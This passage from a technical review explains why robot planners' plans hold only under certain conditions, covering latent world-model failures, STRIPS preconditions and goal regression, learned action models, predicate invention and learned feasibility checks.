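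Jia and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave planners short simulated tasks for which they already had a working solution. Whenever a planner failed, they computed the score it would have given that solution. If the solution scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault; otherwise, the scoring was. With the model DINO-WM, search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures on PushT, where a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into position. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, scoring was at fault in all 67 failures.

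The score used on Metaworld worked well on the states that the arm actually reached, where it rated a randomly chosen success better than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. On the model's predictions of those states, it did so only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers made the search four times larger, it found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks, but the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43. On PushT, where the model's predictions were good enough, the same change raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. A second model, JEPA-WM, improved slightly on both, so a larger search doesn't always reduce success on Metaworld. Relying on a model also gave worse results in a comparison without any search. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, the researchers retrieved 30 similar stretches of recorded demonstrations.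 Averaging their actions, without using a model, solved 127 tasks, while using a model to select the best of the 30 solved at most 87.

A planner can succeed often even when it scores candidate plans poorly. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) executed the candidates that two released planners had considered. In a maze task, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, yet the top-scored candidate at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. The search had already narrowed the candidates by then, and Zhang and Li found that choosing by score was better than chance overall, so the score is not useless. But much of the success came from searching widely and replanning. A robot that had to commit to one plan would lose the benefit of replanning, and its user could not tell this from the 91% figure.

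### Limits set by the planner

Some conditions have nothing to do with the environment. For example, the target must not lie too far beyond the end of the rollout. When Alrasheed and colleagues placed the target twenty steps ahead of a five-step rollout, their learned model did about as well as the perfect simulator (40% against 41%), so better prediction would barely have helped.

To see what goes wrong, the researchers took expert demonstrations of opening and closing doors and drawers, and compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random sequences. Fewer than 1% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's when the target was five steps ahead, but 33% did when it was twenty steps ahead. For closing a drawer, 75% scored better at the longer distance. When the researchers extended the rollout to twenty steps, no random sequence beat the expert on any of the four tasks.

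Part of the problem is that candidate plans all score about equally badly when the target is many steps ahead. On one task, the best candidate's distance to the target was 40% below the average when the target was five steps ahead, but only 3% below when it was twenty steps ahead. Trying ten times as many candidates produced no successes in 60 episodes of three tasks that the planner had been failing. Adding subgoals five steps ahead raised success from 30% to 76%, but these subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot on its own would not have.

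A five-step planner's plans are valid only if the target is no more than five to ten steps away. The planner returns a best candidate even when the target is farther than that or cannot be reached at all.

*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, a paper by Vesessook and Yang for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, describes a different mismatch. The planner scores the state at the last step of its plan, but the controller executes only the first few steps before planning again, so it never directly brings about the state that was scored. A plan in which the arm waits for four steps and then moves to the drawer scores as well as one in which the arm moves at once and stays there. A controller that executes one step and replans could therefore wait forever, even though each plan would end in a predicted success.

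When Vesessook and Yang scored the last step that the controller would execute, performance recovered on PushT and on TwoRoom, a task in which an agent moves between two rooms. Summing the scores over all steps largely restored performance on a wider set of standard tasks. Neither change was enough for a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where the best scoring method based on the latent state reached 26.5%. A planner that chose waypoints and left the movements between them to a local controller reached 78.8% to 92.7%.

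Reaching a goal can require moves that at first lead away from it, such as going through a distant door or opening a drawer before closing it. In an example from *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026), an agent guided by ordinary latent distance stops near a wall, but with the same world model and a different metric, it goes through the doorway.

### What happens when conditions change

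A developer can find some hidden conditions by changing one thing at a time and measuring success again. Maes and colleagues did this on the PushT task for *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for such tests. They took each starting position and goal image from the same recording, 25 time steps apart, and gave the planner 50 steps to reach the goal. Every goal was therefore reachable, but a user's own goal image might not be. The planner drew 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds and carried out all 25 steps of its chosen plan before replanning.

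Under the conditions of the training data, LeWorldModel reached 94% of the goals, DINO-WM 92% and PLDM, another joint-embedding model, 78%. A policy that imitated the demonstrations reached 75%. TD-MPC2 reached only 12%, although the same implementation did well on other tasks when it could gather its own data. The researchers suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the recordings, where its predictions were unreliable. In a plot, its latent states quickly leave the region that the training data covered.

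The researchers then ran 256 trials with LeWorldModel and PLDM at each of four stages, moving further from the training data each time. They took starts and goals first from the expert recordings used in training, then from expert recordings held out of training, then from recordings of random actions, and finally from random actions in scenes with altered colours, shapes, sizes and other properties. Prediction error rose with the distance from the training data, but within each stage, successful and failed plans had largely the same range of errors, so a low average error did not show that a plan would work. Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, more than the size of the error, cause the failures. Another explanation may be that averaging over the whole trajectory hides a small error in one quantity that matters, such as the block's angle.

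A separate test changed one property at a time, with all starts and goals taken from random actions. The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Colour of the pusher | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the block | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Colour of the target marker | 14 | 10 | 20 |
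| Size of the pusher | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Size of the block | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Size of the target marker | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| Shape of the pusher | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Angle of the pusher | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Angle of the target marker | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Position of the target marker | 32 | 18 | 4 |
| Velocity of the pusher | 16 | 16 | 14 |

DINO-WM's largest drop, from 92% to 20%, came from using starts and goals that an expert would not have produced, with the scene itself unchanged. Most of the percentages are multiples of two, which suggests 50 trials each, so differences of a few points between cells mean little, but the effect of the background is far too large to be chance. LeWorldModel fell from 51% to 6% when the background changed colour, though the drop was smaller with green, probably because the target marker in the training scenes was green. A white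 or green background is thus a validity condition of its plans, even though the background has no effect on how the block moves, and nobody could have guessed this condition from the 94% score.

### Larger models and more data

A larger model can help when a smaller one misses a visible condition, such as the angle of a keyhole, but even the largest model can't detect a lock that the image doesn't show. More accurate prediction also leaves a planner with fewer errors to exploit. Jia and colleagues demonstrated the reverse by storing the numbers in DINO-WM's PushT predictor less precisely. Scoring was at fault in 22% of the failures at full precision and in 91% at four bits per number. But more accurate prediction doesn't help when the planner sets the limit, which is why Alrasheed and colleagues gained no range from a larger predictor.

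The source of the training data matters more than the amount. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) addresses the errors that planning exposes by adding new trajectories to the training set, so that it covers the states a planner leads the model into. The variety of the data also affects whether a world model is worth using. *Stress-Testing Offline Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning* found that planning with a learned model beat model-free methods when layouts varied or data were scarce, while model-free methods did better when good data were plentiful. Neither result shows how well a much larger model trained on much more varied data would perform, and Maes and colleagues call the scaling of world models an open question.

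A robot could correct its prediction about the office drawers by pulling 100 of them at random. It would then estimate the chance of opening one at 50%, give or take 5 points, which is far closer to the truth than the 98% it would get from any number of recordings of the staff. Random actions are a poor way to learn longer tasks, though, because they seldom lead to the situations that matter. Even for the drawers, the model would give every one the same 50% chance until someone recorded which ones were locked.

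## Explicit preconditions, written by hand and learned

Symbolic planners describe the world as a list of facts, and each action by the facts it requires and the facts it changes. If the list includes whether a drawer is locked, the planner can make "the drawer is unlocked" a requirement for opening it. A program can then calculate which facts a whole plan depends on, but only those in the planner's vocabulary. Researchers first wrote that vocabulary by hand, and more recently they have tried to have programs learn it.

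### Working backwards from the goal

STRIPS was a planning program at the Stanford Research Institute for a mobile robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe each of its actions by a precondition, a list of facts that the action adds and a list of facts that it deletes. The action is available only when its precondition is true, and any fact on neither list stays as it was. The plan for putting the mug away could look like this:

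| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | drawer unlocked, drawer closed, hand empty | drawer open | drawer closed |
| Pick up the mug | mug on table, hand empty | mug in hand | mug on table, hand empty |
| Put the mug in | mug in hand, drawer open, mug fits | mug in drawer, hand empty | mug in hand |
| Close the drawer | drawer open, hand empty | drawer closed | drawer open |

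The goal is "mug in drawer, drawer closed". To find out what the plan depends on, a program can start from the goal and work back through the steps, a technique known as goal regression. A recent blog post that borrows the 1972 paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, gives the rule for a set of facts $g$ and an action $a$:

$$\mathrm{regr}(g, a) = (g \setminus \mathrm{add}(a)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a)$$

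The rule applies only if $a$ deletes nothing in $g$. It removes from $g$ the facts that the action makes true and adds the facts that the action needs. Closing the drawer makes "drawer closed" true and needs "drawer open" and "hand empty". Just before that step, the mug must therefore be in the drawer, the drawer open and the hand empty. Applying the rule three more times gives the conditions for the whole plan.

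| Steps still to do | Facts that must be true now |
|---|---|
| None | mug in drawer, drawer closed |
| Close | mug in drawer, drawer open, hand empty |
| Put in, close | mug in hand, drawer open, mug fits |
| Pick up, put in, close | mug on table, hand empty, drawer open, mug fits |
| Open, pick up, put in, close | mug on table, hand empty, drawer closed, drawer unlocked, mug fits |

If the action descriptions are correct, the remaining steps reach the goal if and only if every fact in the row is true. The rows also show how long each condition matters. The lock matters only until the drawer is open, but the mug's size matters until the mug is inside. Regression can also expose a bad plan. If the robot picked up the mug before opening the drawer, the conditions just before the opening step would include both "mug in hand" and "hand empty", which can't both be true.

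All five facts in the bottom row of the table concern the starting state. The other kinds of validity condition are implicit in the action descriptions. For example, "pick up the mug" always adds "mug in hand", so the plan assumes that the grip will hold, but no row lists that assumption.

### Triangle tables

Fikes and colleagues stored these conditions with the plan, in a format they called a triangle table. Each row belongs to one step, with an extra row at the bottom for the goal. The leftmost column lists facts from the starting state. Every other column lists the facts that one step adds, repeated in each lower row until a later step deletes them. STRIPS marks the facts in each row that the step needs.

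To find the conditions for continuing from step 3, a program collects the marked facts in row 3 and below that come from the starting state or from steps 1 and 2. This block of the table is the third kernel. It leaves out conditions that steps 3 and 4 will produce, so for the mug plan it contains exactly "mug in hand, drawer open, mug fits". The plan's five kernels are the five rows of the regression table, read from the bottom up.

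Another program, PLANEX, used the kernels to carry out the plan. After every action, it searched backward from the goal's kernel for one that was true, then executed that kernel's step. If no kernel was true, STRIPS made a new plan. If somebody drops the mug into the drawer while the robot is opening it, the kernel for closing the drawer is then true, so PLANEX skips two steps. If the mug instead slips from the gripper and lands on the table, the kernel for picking it up is true, and PLANEX repeats that step.

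The stored plans had variables in place of particular rooms and boxes, which gave PLANEX more ways to satisfy a kernel. In one experiment, the robot was going through a second room into a third when it found a box blocking the door. PLANEX found a different choice of rooms that satisfied the first kernel, and the robot went around through a fourth room. Researchers still use regression over example plans. The blog post describes Moose, a planner presented at the AAAI-26 conference, which turns such plans into general rules. It solved more problems than leading planners and was faster.

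Fikes and colleagues noted that the first kernel of a long plan could contain too many facts for their theorem prover to check. They suggested keeping only the main ones and leaving out, say, that the doors along the route are open, since the robot could open a closed door when it got there. If an action kept failing to produce one of its listed effects, they wanted the system to drop the effect from the list, add a precondition that guaranteed it, or change the robot's routine for the action so that it worked as described. They acknowledged that they had no algorithm for any of this, so they had no way to find a missing precondition.

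### The qualification problem

The table above lists three preconditions for opening the drawer, but cutlery could also jam it, the handle could come off, or someone could have painted it shut. The difficulty of listing every precondition for an action is called the qualification problem. John McCarthy illustrated it in 1980 with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. It is easy to think of more requirements, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply.

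The frame problem concerns effects instead. Opening a drawer leaves the mug's position, the lamp and nearly everything else unchanged, and a logical description has to include this. Doing so for four actions and 100 facts could take almost 400 statements. STRIPS avoids them by treating every fact not listed in an action's effects as unchanged. This adds a validity condition, because it assumes that only the robot's actions change the facts. The freezer door that swung shut by itself in *OpenRUA* would violate that assumption. ExoPredicator, a recent learning system, relaxes it by also modelling processes that the agent doesn't cause.

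McCarthy's answer to the qualification problem was to reason by default. A rule can have a single catch-all condition:

$$\text{pull} \land \text{closed} \land \neg\,\text{abnormal} \rightarrow \text{open}$$

Other rules then list things that count as abnormal, such as a lock or a jam. Circumscription, McCarthy's formal method, assumes no more abnormalities than the known facts require. If the facts include no lock or jam, it follows that the drawer opens, and nobody has to rule out every possible obstacle first. If someone adds that cutlery is jamming the drawer, the conclusion no longer follows.

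Circumscription can fail even on simple stories. Suppose someone turns a key to lock a drawer, and then the robot pulls on the drawer. Both actions normally work, but here one of them must fail. Either the key locks the drawer and the pull is abnormal, or turning the key is abnormal and the drawer opens. Each outcome has a single abnormality that the other lacks, so circumscription allows both and can't conclude that the drawer stays shut. Logicians later fixed such cases by distinguishing abnormalities caused by an earlier event from unexplained ones.

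A more serious weakness for planning is that defaults have no probabilities. Default reasoning would accept all twenty conditions of the four-mug plan, and therefore the whole plan, even though the plan fails about one time in three if the conditions are independent. Defaults shorten the rule a planner applies, but someone still has to write down that a jam counts as abnormal before a report of jammed cutlery can change the conclusion.

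### Conditions set by the robot's skills

Instead of asking a programmer which facts matter, researchers can ask which facts planning with a given set of skills requires. A skill, in this work, has three parts: a policy, a rule for when to stop, and an initiation set, which is the set of states from which the robot can execute the skill. The skill's image is the set of states that the robot might end up in, given where it might have started. A plan with skills $o_1$ and $o_2$, starting somewhere in the set $Z$, is feasible if

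$$Z \subseteq I_{o_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Im}(o_1, Z) \subseteq I_{o_2}.$$

The second test requires that $o_2$ can start from every state in which $o_1$ might end. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) restates a result that Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez proved in 2014, that symbols for the initiation sets and the symbols needed to compute the images are necessary and sufficient for planning with those skills. They are sufficient because the test uses nothing else, and necessary because the planner could not check some step of some plan if one were missing.

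Konidaris gives the example of a robot that moves an apple between two boxes. It has two skills for moving its gripper above a box, one for closing the gripper loosely around the apple, one for grasping and one for letting go. Grasping works only after the gripper has closed loosely around the apple, so the vocabulary must include a symbol for that intermediate position. It has no symbol for the colour of the boxes, because no skill depends on colour.

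Computing an image is intractable in general, but it is easy for a skill that ends in the same set of states wherever it starts. With $n$ such skills, $2n$ symbols are enough, and a program can work out in advance which skills can follow which. If a skill sets some variables and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is a STRIPS-like description that an ordinary planner can use.

In practice a robot is often unsure which state it is in. Andersen and Konidaris (2017), in *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations*, therefore replace the sets with probabilities. If $Z(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the distribution of end states is

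$$\mathrm{Im}(o, Z)(s') = \frac{\int P(s' \mid s, o)\, Z(s)\, P(I_o \mid s)\, ds}{\int Z(s)\, P(I_o \mid s)\, ds}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the skill can run at all, and multiplying these probabilities along a plan gives its chance of running to completion. The formula also handles conditions that steps share. If a drawer is unlocked with probability 98%, the first opening can run with probability 98%, and the image then gives weight only to states in which the drawer was unlocked. The total therefore stays at 98% if the agent closes the drawer and opens it again, whereas treating the two openings as independent would give 96%. To learn such a model with fewer trials, Andersen and Konidaris had an agent choose the skills expected to reduce its uncertainty most. This worked better than random or greedy exploration in two computer games.

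The theorem identifies the symbols that planning needs, but a robot still has to learn from its sensors where each initiation set ends, which camera images can't reveal if the lock is out of view. (Model preconditions draw a similar boundary around the states where a model's numerical error is small.)

### Keeping every fact that was true in every success

A program that learns preconditions from recordings usually can't tell a real requirement from a coincidence. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, treat every coincidence as a requirement. Their program receives recordings of successful plans in which every fact in the vocabulary is visible. For each action $a$, it keeps as preconditions all the facts that were true every time, and as effects all the changes that it saw:

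$$\mathrm{pre}(a) = \bigcap_{\langle s,a,s'\rangle} s, \qquad \mathrm{eff}(a) = \bigcup_{\langle s,a,s'\rangle} (s' \setminus s)$$

Here $s$ is the list of facts before the action and $s'$ the list after it. Suppose the recordings contain two successful openings of the drawer.

| | Drawer | Lock | Hand | Lamp | Mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first opening | closed | unlocked | empty | on | on table |
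| Before the second opening | closed | unlocked | empty | on | in sink |
| Learned precondition | closed | unlocked | empty | on | none |

The mug's position differed, so it can't be a requirement. The other four facts stay as the learned preconditions. They must include every true precondition, because the action could not have succeeded if any of the true ones had been unmet. So whenever the learned preconditions hold, the true ones hold too, and the action will work.

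The learned model can miss an effect if the recordings never show it. If opening this drawer also switches on the lamp, but the lamp was already on in both recordings, the program won't list that effect. It will, however, list "lamp on" as a precondition, so the planner will use the action only when the lamp is already on and the missing effect makes no difference. Any plan that the planner finds in the learned model will therefore reach its goal in the real environment.

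The drawback is that the planner cannot use many good plans. If the lamp does not affect the drawer, the robot could open the drawer in the dark, but the planner finds no plan when the lamp is off. One recording of the robot opening the drawer in the dark would remove the condition that the lamp be on. In Stern and Juba's example, a truck's first recorded journey leaves a condition about where a package is, and a second journey with the package elsewhere removes it.

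They also calculated how many recordings are enough. With $|A|$ actions, $|X|$ variables and at most $d$ values per variable, it suffices to have

$$m \ge \frac{(2\ln d)\,|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X| + \log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

recordings for the planner to find a plan for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of new problems of the same kind, with probability $1-\delta$. For four actions, twenty yes-or-no facts, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, this comes to about 3,030. Forty facts would take about 5,250. These are worst-case figures, and many domains would need far fewer.

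Only this count depends on new problems resembling the recorded ones. If the robot moves somewhere different, it may find fewer plans, but those plans will still work as long as the actions work the same way. Safe learning also works with recordings of the office staff, who knew which drawers were locked. Every drawer they opened was unlocked, so "unlocked" would correctly remain a precondition. All of this depends on the recordings including whether each drawer was locked.

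*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) compares such cautious models with optimistic ones, which it calls complete. If a working plan exists, a complete model contains one, though the plans it produces may fail. Complete models can make use of failed attempts. If the robot fails to open a drawer in a situation that differs from a success only in the lock, the lock must matter. Using both kinds of model makes it possible to identify plans that will certainly work and goals that are certainly out of reach. For the remaining goals, the recordings aren't enough to tell whether a working plan exists.

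### Learning the vocabulary

Safe learning still requires someone to list the facts that might matter. Predicate invention is meant to produce that list from experience. A predicate is a property or relation that is true or false of particular objects, such as "is open" for a drawer.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard et al., 2025) starts with a robot's skills and no predicates. A foundation model, here a large pretrained network that handles both text and images, proposes sequences of skills for the robot to try. The program favours sequences that it predicts will give a chosen mix of successes and failures, such as half of each, and that include pairs of skills it has seldom run in succession. After each skill, the robot records the new state and whether the skill succeeded.

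SkillWrapper adds a predicate only when its existing ones can't distinguish a success from a failure of the same skill. This happens when both attempts satisfied the skill's learned preconditions or when both appear to have had the same effects. For example, two attempts at stacking may both satisfy the preconditions, but only one works. The foundation model receives the pair and proposes, in words, a predicate that would tell them apart. It then labels the images by whether the predicate appears true in them. SkillWrapper keeps the predicate only if it helps explain the full set of recorded attempts. Yang and colleagues used the resulting preconditions to plan long tasks that their real robots had not attempted before.

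A person can read the resulting preconditions because the predicates are in words. But the same foundation model writes the predicates and judges the images, and it can be wrong in either task. Scoring each predicate on all the attempts filters out some of these mistakes. The program also discards small groups of unusual effects as noise, which could remove a real but rare effect.

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) learns preconditions and effects from images and numbered actions, without using language. Each task has 3,000 to 12,000 records, each containing an image, the number of the action the robot took next, and the image afterwards. A neural network is trained to compress images of the same arrangement into the same discrete code. A constraint solver then assigns yes-or-no facts to every code, and preconditions and effects to every action, so that the actions reproduce the recorded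 changes. Another network learns to read the facts from new images. The facts have no names, so a person would have to work out what "fact 12" stands for.

Successes alone can't settle the preconditions in this design, because an action with no preconditions would fit every success. Stern and Juba solve this by keeping as many conditions as possible. Ajith and Chamzas instead assume that an action is impossible in any arrangement where the records never show it, but let the solver make exceptions, with a penalty for each. The solver made 13 exceptions for photographs of a dinner table. Among equally good models, it chooses those with shorter lists of effects, then those with shorter lists of preconditions. If nobody tried an action in some arrangement, the learned preconditions may wrongly rule it out there.

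Explicit preconditions and effects helped the robot plan. Ajith and Chamzas tested STRIPS-WM on 200 pairs of start and goal images at every plan length. It found a working plan every time for stacking blocks, which had 16 possible arrangements, and for the photographed table, which had 71. Two planners that searched with the same learned dynamics network, but without preconditions, did much worse as plans grew longer. However, these worlds were small, and the records covered the states that the tests needed. On a simulated table with 101 arrangements, longer plans succeeded less often, even though the learned actions reproduced every recorded change exactly.

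### Predicting facts along with actions

Most learned policies output movements but don't predict what those movements will achieve. A developer can train a separate network to predict the resulting facts, but its predictions may not match the policy's movements. If pushing a block left and pushing it right are both reasonable, the policy could choose left while the other network predicts the result of pushing right.

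Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, avoid this with a method called PACTS. One generative network refines random noise into a sequence of movements and a score between 0 and 1 for each fact at each future step. People supply the list of facts and the preconditions and effects of every skill. For recordings of a real robot, they also mark the facts at a few key frames, and software fills in the frames between. When the robot acts, a standard planner chooses a skill, and the network generates movements and scores. The robot executes the first movement, looks again and repeats. The program treats any fact that scores above 0.5 as true when it checks whether the skill has finished and when it replans.

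*Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral dissertation (Quartey, 2026), reports results for one simulated task in which a robot had to press a button to open a barrier and then push two blocks into place. In the best configuration, PACTS received the full reward of 1.00, against 0.83 for a policy that generated only movements, and the facts it produced were 94% accurate, against 79% for a separate predictor. A network that shared its image processing but produced movements and facts separately received 0.77, with 89% accuracy. The rewards are averages over seven runs.

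Results were mixed on two more realistic kitchen tasks. PACTS earned slightly more reward with the same configuration (0.96 against 0.93) but less with a different training method (0.91 against 0.99), where its facts were also less accurate than the separate predictor's. Predicting facts jointly therefore doesn't reliably make a robot better at a fixed task. Its main advantage is that a planner can combine the skills in new ways and detect when a plan has stopped working. In a demonstration, an adversary closed the barrier while the robot was aligning a block. The predicted facts changed, and the planner had the robot reopen the barrier before returning to the block.

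Unlike the latent models in earlier sections, PACTS produces a planned future state that a person can read. Quartey warns that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. The predicted facts are also not independent measurements of what happened, because the same network that chooses the movements produces them.

### When the vocabulary lacks the condition

Suppose that cutlery jams the drawer and no fact in the vocabulary stands for a jam. With handwritten preconditions, the robot pulls, the drawer stays shut, and every fact is the same as before. The first kernel is still true, so PLANEX has the robot pull again. Even if PACTS correctly predicts that the drawer is still closed, the planner starts from the same facts and arrives at the same plan. Nothing makes either system try anything else unless a programmer has limited the number of attempts.

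Safe learning loses its guarantee when the recordings omit a relevant fact, such as whether a drawer is locked, because the guarantee assumes that the recorded facts determine the outcome. An unnecessary precondition may still protect the robot by accident. If the staff lock the drawers when they switch off the lights, a robot that has learned the precondition "lamp on" won't try to open them at night. A single recording of someone opening a drawer in the dark removes that precondition, so the robot loses this protection.

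With the two systems that learn their own vocabulary, developers can at least detect that something is wrong. Suppose that in STRIPS-WM, the same pull from images with the same code sometimes opened the drawer and sometimes didn't. No single list of effects could reproduce both results, so the solver would have to record an exception, and a developer who looked at the exceptions would know that the facts were too coarse. This works only during training. When Ajith and Chamzas ran their plans on a simulated robot arm that could drop or misplace things, the arm sometimes left an object between two of the usual positions. The new arrangement matched none of the 101 learned ones, the network that reads facts from images became unreliable, and the system never recovered from these errors. It did recover from failed grasps that left the objects in a familiar arrangement.

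SkillWrapper comes closest to filling the gap. A failed pull and a successful one form the kind of contrasting pair that triggers a new predicate, and if a fork is sticking out of the drawer, the foundation model may well identify it. If the fork is inside, the two images look the same, so the model has no visible difference to describe. Yang and colleagues assume that a skill's outcome depends only on the state and that the robot can observe whether the skill succeeded. A hidden jam is consistent with both assumptions, but the camera doesn't show that part of the state. The robot would have to learn about the jam some other way, such as by feeling the drawer's resistance or asking someone.

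Quartey proposes treating repeated failure as a reason to expand the vocabulary. If the robot keeps failing to find a workable grasp, for instance, it could inspect the surrounding objects, have a foundation model suggest what is missing and test the suggestion against new observations. He also wants robots to distinguish between not having seen an obstacle and having evidence that there is none, which PLANEX and PACTS don't do for facts outside their vocabulary. To test this ability, he suggests deliberately leaving a relevant object or condition out of the task. Ordinary benchmarks can't measure it, because their designers have usually made sure the vocabulary is sufficient for the task.

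## Learned tests of whether a predicted state can be trusted

A developer who can't list the conditions a plan depends on can still train a second network to check the plan's predictions. Some of these networks estimate whether the agent can reach the predicted state. Others estimate how far off the world model's prediction will be. Either kind can detect a bad plan without identifying which condition failed. But these networks also learn from examples, so their estimates are also reliable only under certain conditions.

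### Can the agent reach the target?

Some planners generate a state to aim for and then look for a way to reach it, but that state may be impossible. For example, a network that generates pictures of tidy kitchens may produce one with a mug halfway through the front of a drawer. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) call the network that proposes these states a generator and the states targets. They add an evaluator, a small network that estimates whether the agent can reach a target.

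Let $D_\pi(s, g)$ be the number of steps that an agent with policy $\pi$ takes to reach target $g$ from state $s$. It is infinite if the agent never arrives. The target's feasibility within $\tau$ steps is the probability

$$p(D_\pi(s,g) \le \tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} p(D_\pi(s,g) = t).$$

Formally, a target is feasible if the agent's probability of reaching it is above zero. That includes a target reached one time in a thousand, so in practice a program needs a higher threshold. The probability also depends on the policy, since a robot with a poor policy may never reach a state that it would reach every time with a better one.

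Zhao and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with a game. An agent moves one square at a time across a grid with lava traps, collects a sword and a shield in either order, and then fights a monster. The game ends if the agent steps into lava or approaches the monster without both items. The agent can't drop items.

| Class of target | In the game | In the mug example |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | The agent holding the shield, when a path to it exists | The mug in the closed drawer |
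| Never a real state | A grid with no agent in it | The mug halfway through the drawer front |
| Real, but unreachable from here | The agent without a sword, after it has picked one up | The mug in one piece, after it has broken |

A target state that is possible but unreachable from the agent's present state is easy to overlook, because nothing in the target itself is wrong. The evaluator has to compare the two states to detect the problem. If a target is a set of states, such as "the mug is somewhere in the drawer", it is feasible exactly when at least one state in the set is feasible, even if the others are impossible.

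The evaluator learns from recorded steps. For a step from $s$ to $s'$, it updates its estimate by the rule

$$D_\pi(s,g) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \text{ is in the target,} \\ \infty & \text{if the episode ended at } s' \text{ outside the target,} \\ 1 + D_\pi(s',g) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A state one step from the target gets the value 1, the state before it gets 2, and updates carry the count back to earlier states. If the target is impossible, no state ever gets the value 1, so each update adds another step and the estimate keeps growing, without anyone having to label the target as impossible.

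The evaluator outputs a histogram instead of a single number of steps. In the experiments it had 16 bins. The first 15 hold the probabilities of reaching the target in exactly 1 to 15 steps, and the last holds the probability of taking longer or never arriving. Suppose the histogram gives 10% for three steps, 60% for four, 20% for five and 10% for the last bin. The target's feasibility is then 70% within four steps and 90% within five, so planners with different horizons can use the same histogram. But this histogram can't distinguish a target 20 steps away from an impossible one, so a developer who needs distant targets has to add bins.

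The hardest part is choosing the training examples. Developers usually use hindsight relabelling, which pairs a recorded step with another state from the same run and treats that state as the target. The agent has visited all of these states, so every target is real. Training only on these pairs leaves out the generator's false targets, so the evaluator's estimate of how many steps it takes to reach one could be anything, including two. A planner looking for a short route would then choose the false target.

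Zhao and colleagues therefore take only half of the examples from a single run. In another quarter of the examples, the target is a fresh output of the generator, which may be false. In the remaining quarter, it comes from another run of the same task. For example, the agent may have picked up the sword first in one run and the shield first in another. A step where it held only the sword can then be paired with a state where it held only the shield. That state is real, but the agent can't reach it without dropping the sword.

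The researchers added the evaluator to three existing planning agents. Two of these agents trained on 50 tasks for 1.5 million steps and then attempted 80 new tasks, some with more lava and some with less. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times. In the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the generator's targets were never real states, and about 5% were real but unreachable. Skipper, an agent that plans a route through several generated states, chose false targets significantly less often with the evaluator and did better on the new tasks.

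False targets harm LEAP more because this agent plans a single chain of subgoals, and one false subgoal ruins the chain. If each of three subgoals independently had an 8% chance of being false, 22% of chains would contain at least one false subgoal. LEAP failed too often on a 12 by 12 grid for the researchers to analyse the results, so they used an 8 by 8 grid, where the evaluator improved LEAP's performance. The remaining agent, Dyna, trains on both real and predicted steps. It skipped any predicted state that had less than a 5% chance of being reachable in one step, and its performance also improved significantly.

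The best mix of examples depended on the task. For Skipper, extra pairs from other runs helped most in the sword-and-shield game. In a version where the agent starts with both items, picking something up can't make any real state unreachable, and extra examples from the generator helped most. The standard mix is a compromise for developers who don't know in advance which false targets their agent will meet.

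In these grid games, the agent could see everything, and a program could calculate the true distances to check the evaluator against. If the camera can't show whether a drawer is locked, the evaluator, like a world model, can't distinguish locked drawers from unlocked ones, so it rates "drawer open" as equally feasible for both.

The evidence is also weaker for agents that plan in a learned latent space. The evaluator must judge whether the agent has reached a target, but two latent states are almost never identical. For DreamerV2, a predecessor of DreamerV3, Zhao and colleagues treated two states as the same if their codes were close and the agent predicted similar rewards and values for both. After 100,000 steps on Atari games, the gain was negligible. They suggest that DreamerV2's codes keep changing for much of its training, so the evaluator has to keep adapting, and they expect a difference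 in longer runs, which they lacked the resources for. In his doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) adds that the method won't apply where the environment responds to actions in new or unknown ways. For example, the evaluator can handle a new arrangement of lava, but not a change that suddenly lets the agent drop a sword.

### Is the model accurate here?

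A target can be reachable even though the planned action won't reach it. "The mug is in the drawer" is a possible state, but if the robot lets go of the mug too early, the mug ends up on the floor. To catch this, a test has to judge the prediction for a particular action. LaGrassa and Kroemer (2022), in *Learning Model Preconditions for Planning with Multiple Models*, train a network called a model deviation estimator to predict the distance $\hat d$ between the next state that a model predicts and the one that really follows. The model precondition is then the set of states and actions where that distance is below a tolerance:

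$$\mathrm{pre}(M) = \{(s,a) \mid \hat d(s,a) < d_{\max}\}$$

Unlike a symbolic precondition, a model precondition can hold even when the action fails. For example, pulling a locked drawer can fall inside the model precondition, provided the model predicts that the drawer stays shut.

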